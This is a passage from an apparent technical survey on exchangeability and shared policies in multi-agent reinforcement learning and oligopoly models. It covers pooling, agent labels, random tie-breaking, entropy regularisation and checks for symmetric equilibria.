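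Each firm learns its own policy by playing against the others, with prices and demands that vary continuously. Pieroth and colleagues then calculate an upper bound on how much each firm could gain by deviating. The learned policies were reliably close to an equilibrium, both when firms saw everyone's demand and when they saw only the date. When firms had different costs, the equilibria included predatory pricing, in which a firm charges little until a rival leaves and then raises its price. This sometimes raised overall welfare, because consumers gained from the low prices and the firm that left was usually the less efficient one.

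This method does not assume exchangeability, since the firms do not share a policy. A single exchangeable policy could express the same behaviour if a firm's cost were part of its state. Separate networks matter more when firms are identical, because only separate networks could then learn behaviour in which a particular firm is the predator.

### Large numbers do not make rivals anonymous

The other methods in this section assume exchangeability before computing anything. Pakes and McGuire store one record for all firms in the same state, Courthoud uses symmetry to shrink the exact game, and the oblivious and stationary equilibria prescribe the same policy for every player. The assumption does not necessarily become harmless as the population grows, even though players have little reason to track one firm among a million.

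An example shows that this is wrong. Suppose that $N$ firms each own equipment for one of two technical standards. In each period, every firm chooses a standard and earns a payoff equal to the share of its rivals that choose the same standard, minus 0.1 if it has to switch equipment. Each firm then independently has a 5 percent chance of an accident that leaves it with equipment for the other standard.

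In one MPE, every firm uses the standard for which firm A currently has equipment. Any firm that deviates matches nobody and loses far more than the switching cost, and firm A does best by keeping its equipment. The industry changes its standard whenever firm A has an accident, which happens about once in twenty periods. This is true for eleven firms and for a million. Firm A is no larger than any other firm, so the light-tail condition holds, but it still changes the industry's standard because every other firm follows it.

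In another MPE, every firm follows the majority. This policy is exchangeable, and with eleven firms the industry changes its standard about once in 170,000 periods. The law of large numbers keeps the industry stable because the accidents are independent and no single one matters. When everyone follows firm A, the accidents are still independent, but the firms' choices are correlated because they all depend on firm A's. The averaging argument therefore assumes that firms do not condition on particular rivals, so it cannot be used to prove this.

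The theorems of Weintraub and colleagues and of Adlakha and colleagues are consistent with this. They show that a policy which ignores individual rivals is nearly a best reply if everyone else uses it too, but not that every equilibrium of a large game has this form. In the example, "always use the first standard" is an oblivious equilibrium. No firm gains by deviating from it, however many firms there are, so an error bound would indicate a perfect approximation even though the industry might be following firm A.

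## Sharing one policy among learning agents

Training several agents as copies of one policy, known as parameter sharing, limits what they can learn, much as assuming exchangeability limits what an economic model can predict. The practice is the default for teams of similar agents, mainly because it makes training more efficient.

### Pooled experience as regularisation

Suppose $n$ robots each have to learn how hard to press a button. Their ideal pressures differ slightly, with variance $v$ around the average. Every trial gives a robot a reading of its own ideal pressure, with noise of variance $s^2$. After $m$ trials, a robot that averages only its own readings has a mean squared error of $s^2/m$. If all the robots instead use the average of everyone's readings, the error is

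$$\frac{s^2}{nm} + v.$$

Pooling divides the noise by $n$, but $v$ remains because no single pressure suits every robot. With ten robots, $s^2 = 100$ and 100 trials each, a robot that learns alone has an error of 1, and sharing does better if $v$ is below 0.9. After 10,000 trials each, that threshold falls to 0.009. Statisticians call this kind of restriction regularisation. It makes the learner less sensitive to noise but adds a systematic error, so it helps most when data are scarce.

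In a team, averaging the agents' estimates rarely reduces the variance by the full factor of $n$, because the agents receive the same reward and so share some of its noise. If the estimates have correlation $\rho$, averaging leaves a fraction $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$ of the variance. For ten agents, this fraction is 0.1 if the estimates are independent and 0.55 if their correlation is 0.5.

More data cannot raise the ceiling that sharing imposes. Hedman (2026), in *MD-BED*, states this as a corollary about teams that gather information. If $J$ is the team's payoff, then

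$$\sup_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n} J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi} J(\pi,\dots,\pi),$$

because every team of copies is also a team of separate policies that happen to be equal. The result concerns what a team could achieve, and Hedman points out that it does not predict which team will train better. It also applies only to a shared objective. Self-interested Cournot firms that learn separately can earn less than the best common policy pays.

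Sharing can also spread errors. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) studies methods that update a team's agents one after another on the same batch of data. Each agent reweights the data to account for the earlier updates, and the weight is a product with one factor per earlier agent. In a voting game constructed in the paper, the expected weight for the $m$-th agent is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, which is about 328 for the seventeenth agent. In a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, each controlling one joint, the variance of the quantity that guides the updates reached about a million.

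A bad update of this kind harms only one agent when each has its own network, but it harms every agent when they share one. Le and Ta cap the weight at 1 and test four methods, all with shared networks, on three StarCraft battles. The uncapped version of their method failed to converge in some runs of one battle, while the capped version remained stable. The test shows how to update a shared policy safely, but it doesn't compare sharing with training separate policies.

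Pooling also assumes that the agents face the same problem. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare one language model that writes a whole answer with several specialists that each write a segment. In their bounds, if each segment earns its reward independently, the specialists need only as much data as the hardest segment requires. If later segments depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and the advantage shrinks. Because the specialists differ from each other, the result applies only to tasks that an engineer could divide among them instead of pooling.

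### What sharing has cost and saved

In 2020 Terry and colleagues argued for sharing one policy among agents that also receive an identity label. In 2022 Yu and colleagues showed that a standard single-agent algorithm, trained on the pooled samples of all agents, did very well on the popular team benchmarks. But the same year, Fu and colleagues showed that a shared policy can fail, however long it trains, in a game where two agents must choose different actions. The two 2022 results are compatible because agents in most benchmarks occupy different positions and can therefore act differently under one policy.

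Recent experiments measure more clearly how much a team loses by sharing one policy. In Hedman's main test, a team has to locate two hidden sources on a plane from twelve noisy readings of signal strength. The agents divide the readings equally, and each chooses where to measure next using only its own earlier readings. The table gives lower-bound estimates, in nats, of how much the pooled readings reveal about the sources, averaged over three training runs. Each nat shrinks the range of plausible source positions by a factor of roughly 2.7.

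| Agents | Shared policy | Shared policy with identity label | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.23 | 9.62 | 9.64 |
| 3 | 7.03 | 8.43 | 8.45 |
| 4 | 6.11 | 7.61 | 7.67 |

Sharing a policy without a label lowered performance by 1.4 to 1.6 nats, or 15 to 20 percent. The policies are deterministic, so unlabelled copies all take their first reading in the same place and diverge later only because noise gives them different readings. Even separate policies that each maximised their own information scored slightly higher than unlabelled copies trained on the team's objective, at 7.18 against 7.03 for three agents.

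The labelled copies matched the separate policies while using one network instead of up to four. All methods trained for the same number of steps, so the table does not show whether sharing a policy speeds up learning.

The clearest measured benefit of sharing is that a shared policy can run with more agents than it was trained with, whereas a set of separate policies includes none for an added agent. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained four copies of a policy to spread out over landmarks, then ran the same policy with two to eight agents. It performed well across that range, while two other methods that can handle changes in team size did much worse. The policy can do this because its network accepts any number of agents, much as sums over rivals make an exchangeable policy independent of their number.

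### Loosening the constraint

An agent indicator is an identity label that a shared policy receives as input. With it, a sufficiently large network can represent any set of separate policies, which removes the ceiling while the agents still learn from pooled data. The label lets agents behave differently, but the objective must reward them for it. When Hedman trained each of three labelled copies to maximise the information in its own readings instead of the team's, they reached 6.63 nats, against 6.51 without the label. Separate policies reached 7.18 under the same objective, probably because their different starting weights made them measure in different places.

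An agent indicator requires stable identities. The agent that trained as number 3 must keep that number in deployment, and a policy trained with eight agents has learned no behaviour for a ninth. If number 3 breaks down, the other agents will not have learned to respond to its absence unless training included such failures.

Agents can also share a policy only with others of their type. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (Braun, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) extends the results for very large teams to teams with a fixed number of types, such as trucks and drones that make deliveries together. Agents of the same type must be identical, and all agents must pursue one common objective and affect each other only through how each type is distributed over its states. Under these conditions, if a central planner sees everything, a finite team has an optimal plan that treats agents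 of the same type as interchangeable. If each agent instead acts independently, using its type's shared policy and based only on its own state and the distributions, the team's loss shrinks as the team grows.

A soft penalty is a compromise between shared and separate policies. Each agent keeps its own policy, and training subtracts $\lambda$ times the squared distance of each policy from the team's average. With $\lambda = 0$ the policies are separate, and as $\lambda$ grows they converge to a single policy. The penalty works well if the agents' needs differ by degree. For the ten robots after 100 trials each, with $v = 0.9$, learning alone and sharing both give an error of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, each robot settles halfway between its own average and the pooled one, and the error falls to 0.55.

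The penalty works badly when agents need different roles. If the two taxis each move a distance $\delta$ from fair coin tosses, in opposite directions, they gain $2\delta^2$ and incur a penalty of $2\lambda\delta^2$. They separate completely if $\lambda$ is below 1 and stay identical if it is above 1. No value of $\lambda$ makes them specialise only partly, because the team gains most from full specialisation.

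### Random numbers that break ties

Patil and colleagues let agents that share a policy take on different roles without labels. At every step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. The network processes information about the other agents through attention, a component that sets how much weight each of them gets. Each agent ignores those whose numbers are lower than its own, so the agent with the highest number chooses without regard to its teammates, and the one with the lowest takes all of them into account. Two copies of the policy in the same state therefore have different inputs, and every agent can still see every task.

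This procedure does the work of the shuffled deck of cards that gives each agent a different action, but it needs no dealer. Patil and colleagues prove that if each of $n$ agents shares $k$ random bits and uses no other randomness, the probability that all of them can choose different actions is the probability that no two have drawn the same bits,

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\Big(1 - \frac{j}{2^k}\Big).$$

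For ten agents this is 0.957 with ten bits and 0.99996 with twenty, whereas independent coin tosses almost never succeed.

In the game that requires two agents to choose different actions, the new method, which uses copies of one policy with random numbers, always succeeded. Six standard methods succeeded half the time when the agents sampled their actions and never when each took its most likely action. With three agents and three actions, the new method again always succeeded, and the standard methods succeeded 22 percent of the time at best. The Multi-Agent Transformer, which makes agents choose in a fixed order and shows each one the earlier choices, also succeeded every time, but someone must set the order and the agents must wait for each other.

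In one ablation, the researchers removed the rule about lower numbers, and in another they replaced it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The success rate fell back to one half both times. Random noise alone therefore does not assign roles, because the agents also need a common way to read each other's numbers.

The method failed to generalise in the simplest setting. After training with two agents and three actions, it scored zero with three agents, while random choices score 22 percent. Training did not converge for five agents, even with extra rewards for partial success, though Patil and colleagues elsewhere place the limit above five. Five agents playing at random earn a reward only 3.8 percent of the time, so the algorithm has few successes to learn from. The formula guarantees that a good shared policy exists, but not that training will find it.

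In a simplified version of StarCraft, copies with random numbers won 83 percent of the five-a-side battles they trained on, whereas the standard methods and both ablated versions won all of them. Without further training, the copies with random numbers won 49.7 percent of eight-a-side battles, and the ablated versions won none. Patil and colleagues credit the ranking for this transfer, but they had to simplify the last part of the network to make it possible, and they tested it on only one pair of battles. In a foraging task, the version without the ranking rule did about as well as the full method, because the agents' different positions already broke the ties.

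The method assumes that every agent hears every broadcast within the same step, which seems to conflict with the paper's suggestion that it needs no synchronised communication. It also redraws the ranking each step, so a job that takes several steps may pass from one agent to another before it is finished unless the state records who is doing it. Above all, the agents must draw their numbers honestly. In the exit game, where a firm earns more by being the only one to stay than by leaving, a self-interested firm would always announce a number close to 1.

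### High entropy without sharing

Agents that train separately can also end up with the same policy. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, which is highest when a policy gives every action equal probability and zero when it always picks the same one. The bonus keeps agents experimenting, and a coefficient $\alpha$ sets its size. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that every finite team game has a threshold for $\alpha$ above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. Any renaming of states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged also leaves this policy unchanged.

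The proof works because entropy has a single peak, at equal probabilities, so a large enough entropy bonus leaves the training rule with a single resting point. Renaming must leave that point unchanged, since otherwise there would be two. Forkel and colleagues keep the agents in place when they define symmetries, but the same argument covers swaps of interchangeable agents. Such agents must therefore end up with the same policy even if each has its own parameters. The theorem assumes a separate parameter for every choice and an exact, continuous gradient. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy updates in finite steps, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in its proof.

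At the resting point, each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's expected payoff given what the others do. For the two taxis, any $\alpha$ above the threshold of 0.5 leads each to drive to work with probability 0.5, and the team earns 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.25$, training ends with one taxi driving to work with probability 0.98 and the other with probability 0.02, and the team earns 1.96. A high $\alpha$ thus imposes exchangeability on separate learners, and here the team loses as much as it would by sharing one policy.

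The effect is useful when agents have to cooperate with partners from other training runs. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, a team can score at most 25 points. Two players trained together with $\alpha = 0.01$ scored 24.51 with each other but 15.45 with partners from other runs, because the players in each run had developed their own code for giving hints. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45. In five-player games, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.08 increased the score with partners from other runs from 0.32 to 21.27, while the score with partners from the same run fell from 24.09 to 23.32. In all these tests, the trained players took their most likely action instead of sampling.

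The counterexample is a game between Alice, who sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, reveal the pet for a deduction from the team's payoff, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob can also decline to guess for a payoff of 1. Using the light requires a code that the rules don't define, so the best policy that respects the game's symmetry is for Alice to reveal the pet and Bob to name it. If the deduction is 3, this policy earns 7, and training with sufficiently high entropy finds it.

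If revealing deducts 8 points, it can still earn a net 2, but training with high entropy does not find this policy. With $\alpha = 8.1$, which was enough to remove the private codes in the version with a smaller deduction, Bob names the pet he has just seen only 71 percent of the time, and his choices earn 6.7 on average. Alice therefore expects $-1.3$ from revealing and prefers the certain payoff of 1. If both players then switch to their most likely actions, she still ends the game, although Bob would now always guess correctly. Training therefore breaks the symmetry when entropy is low and misses the best symmetric policy when it is high. In Yokai, another cooperative game, scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners became equal only when entropy was so high that the agents learned almost nothing useful.

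### When sharing is defensible

The game must have symmetric primitives, which a common reward does not guarantee. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two agents that both receive agent 1's action as their reward. Their interests are identical, but only agent 1 can affect the reward. An engineer who adds up individual rewards into a team reward can also break the symmetry by giving two interchangeable agents unequal weights. A typical sign of asymmetry is that separately trained agents settle into the same roles in every run. If the agents are interchangeable, chance decides which agent takes which role, so the roles vary between runs.

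The task must also not require agents in the same state to act differently, unless they have some way to break ties. A small coordination failure does not justify abandoning sharing, and in many tasks different positions or random shocks soon distinguish the agents. The condition fails if performance stays close to what agents can achieve by randomizing independently. Another sign of failure is a large improvement from adding an identity label, such as the 1.4 nats in Hedman's test.

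The deployed agents must be copies of one another. A warehouse that runs one policy on all its robots meets this condition, but cars from competing manufacturers do not, and neither does a team in which one member keeps learning on its own. Agents trained only with copies of themselves may rely on habits that no outside agent shares. If they do, the payoff drops when an agent from another training run replaces one of the copies. In two-player Hanabi, for example, the score fell from 24.51 to 15.45.

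Finally, the update rule must use each agent's own rewards if the goal is to predict an equilibrium, and the team's total reward if the goal is to find the best common policy. A predicted equilibrium is wrong if one agent can gain by deviating alone, whether or not changing the policy for all agents at once would raise the total. For a team, only that joint change matters, so a common policy can be the best even if one agent could gain by deviating alone.

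### Four checks, in order

The easiest way to check exchangeability is to permute the agents in the simulator before any training. The researcher picks a joint state and a list of actions, swaps two agents' states, observations and actions, and compares the distributions of payoffs and next states. For ten agents, testing the nine swaps of agents with consecutive indices is enough, because every other permutation is a sequence of these. The test often reveals unintended programming choices, such as a simulator that moves agents in list order and so gives agent 1 the right of way at every junction.

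The test covers only the states that the researcher samples, and one failed swap does not prove that two agents differ. For example, two robots built as mirror images pass only if the swap also exchanges "left" and "right". Wang and Lawry prove that two agents are of the same type if a swap preserves payoffs, observations and transitions separately, but that this condition is not necessary. They construct a game in which a swap changes some transition probabilities but never the expected payoff of any policy. They offer no algorithm for finding a relabelling that works.

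Agents of the same type, like players in the same orbit, need not be fully interchangeable. Wang and Lawry count three agents as one type if they can rotate places without changing the game, even though no two of them can swap places. These agents can reasonably share one policy, but that policy should take more as input than the number of agents in each state.

The next check measures how different the agents become when nothing forces them to be alike. Wang and Lawry's types give only a yes-or-no answer, so for a measure of degree they point to system neural diversity (Bettini and colleagues, 2025), the average distance between the behaviours of each pair of agents. Researchers have to measure it on separately trained policies, because copies of one policy without agent labels always score zero. A high score may reflect only arbitrary roles among interchangeable agents, and a low score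 may mean either that roles are useless or that the agents never learned them. For example, two taxis trained with an entropy coefficient above 0.5 score zero, although specialising would raise their payoff by a third.

The third check comes after the shared policy has trained. The researcher freezes all copies but one, replaces that one with an unrestricted learner that can see identities and history, and records how much more it earns than a copy would. In small games, solving the deviator's Bellman equation gives the exact gain. In large games, a learned deviator gives only a lower bound on the gain, because it may have missed a better strategy. A small gain is therefore reassuring only if the deviator trained for a long time and from several starting points.

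The check is more informative with a second deviator that sees only the counts of its rivals, not their identities. Against copies of an exchangeable policy in a game with symmetric primitives, knowing identities gives no advantage, so the two deviators should earn the same. If the deviator that sees identities earns more, either the game is not symmetric or the other deviator trained badly. If the team breaks ties with random numbers, the deviator should also be free to choose the number it announces.

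A single deviator cannot find improvements that need two agents to change at once. To find them, the researcher gives each copy its own parameters, starting from the shared ones, and continues training. For example, if two taxis that toss fair coins start instead at probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies the difference by 1.2, and they specialise fully after 22 steps. Exact copies with exact gradients would never separate, so the check needs some noise. The entropy bonus must also be low, or it will pull the agents back together.

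The table shows three of the checks applied to examples from earlier sections. In the third row, the team earns a reward only if the first half of the agents choose one action and the second half choose the other.

| Shared policy | Does swapping agents change the game? | Gain of a lone deviator | What untied copies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two taxis toss fair coins | No | 0 | Specialise, and the team's payoff rises from 1.5 to 2 |
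| Two Cournot firms each produce 3 | No | 2.25 | Both move to 4 if each follows its own profit, which falls from 18 to 16 |
| Four agents in two halves toss fair coins | Yes, for agents 2 and 3 | 0 | Split by halves, and the payoff rises from 0.125 to 1 |
| Ten robots all choose $a$ | No | 0 | Stay, and miss the better outcome with one $b$ and nine $c$ |
| All firms always use the first technical standard | No | 0 | Stay, and miss the equilibrium in which everyone follows firm A |

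The last two policies pass every check in the table, although other equilibria exist in which the players have roles. Small changes cannot reach these equilibria. No robot gains by being the only one to switch from $a$. Similarly, no firm gains by following firm A while the others keep to the first standard, because it would lose whenever firm A's equipment changes.

To look for such equilibria, the researcher has to train separate policies, with identities visible, from many starting points. In a team, the researcher should also try roles that an expert suggests, since random starts may never produce one robot that chooses $b$ alongside nine that choose $c$. If the purpose is prediction, any equilibrium with roles counts as a possible outcome alongside the shared one, even if it gives the players lower payoffs. A search that finds nothing makes such equilibria less likely but cannot rule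 them out, because learning from random starts may rarely lead to an equilibrium that real firms could reach through history or agreement.
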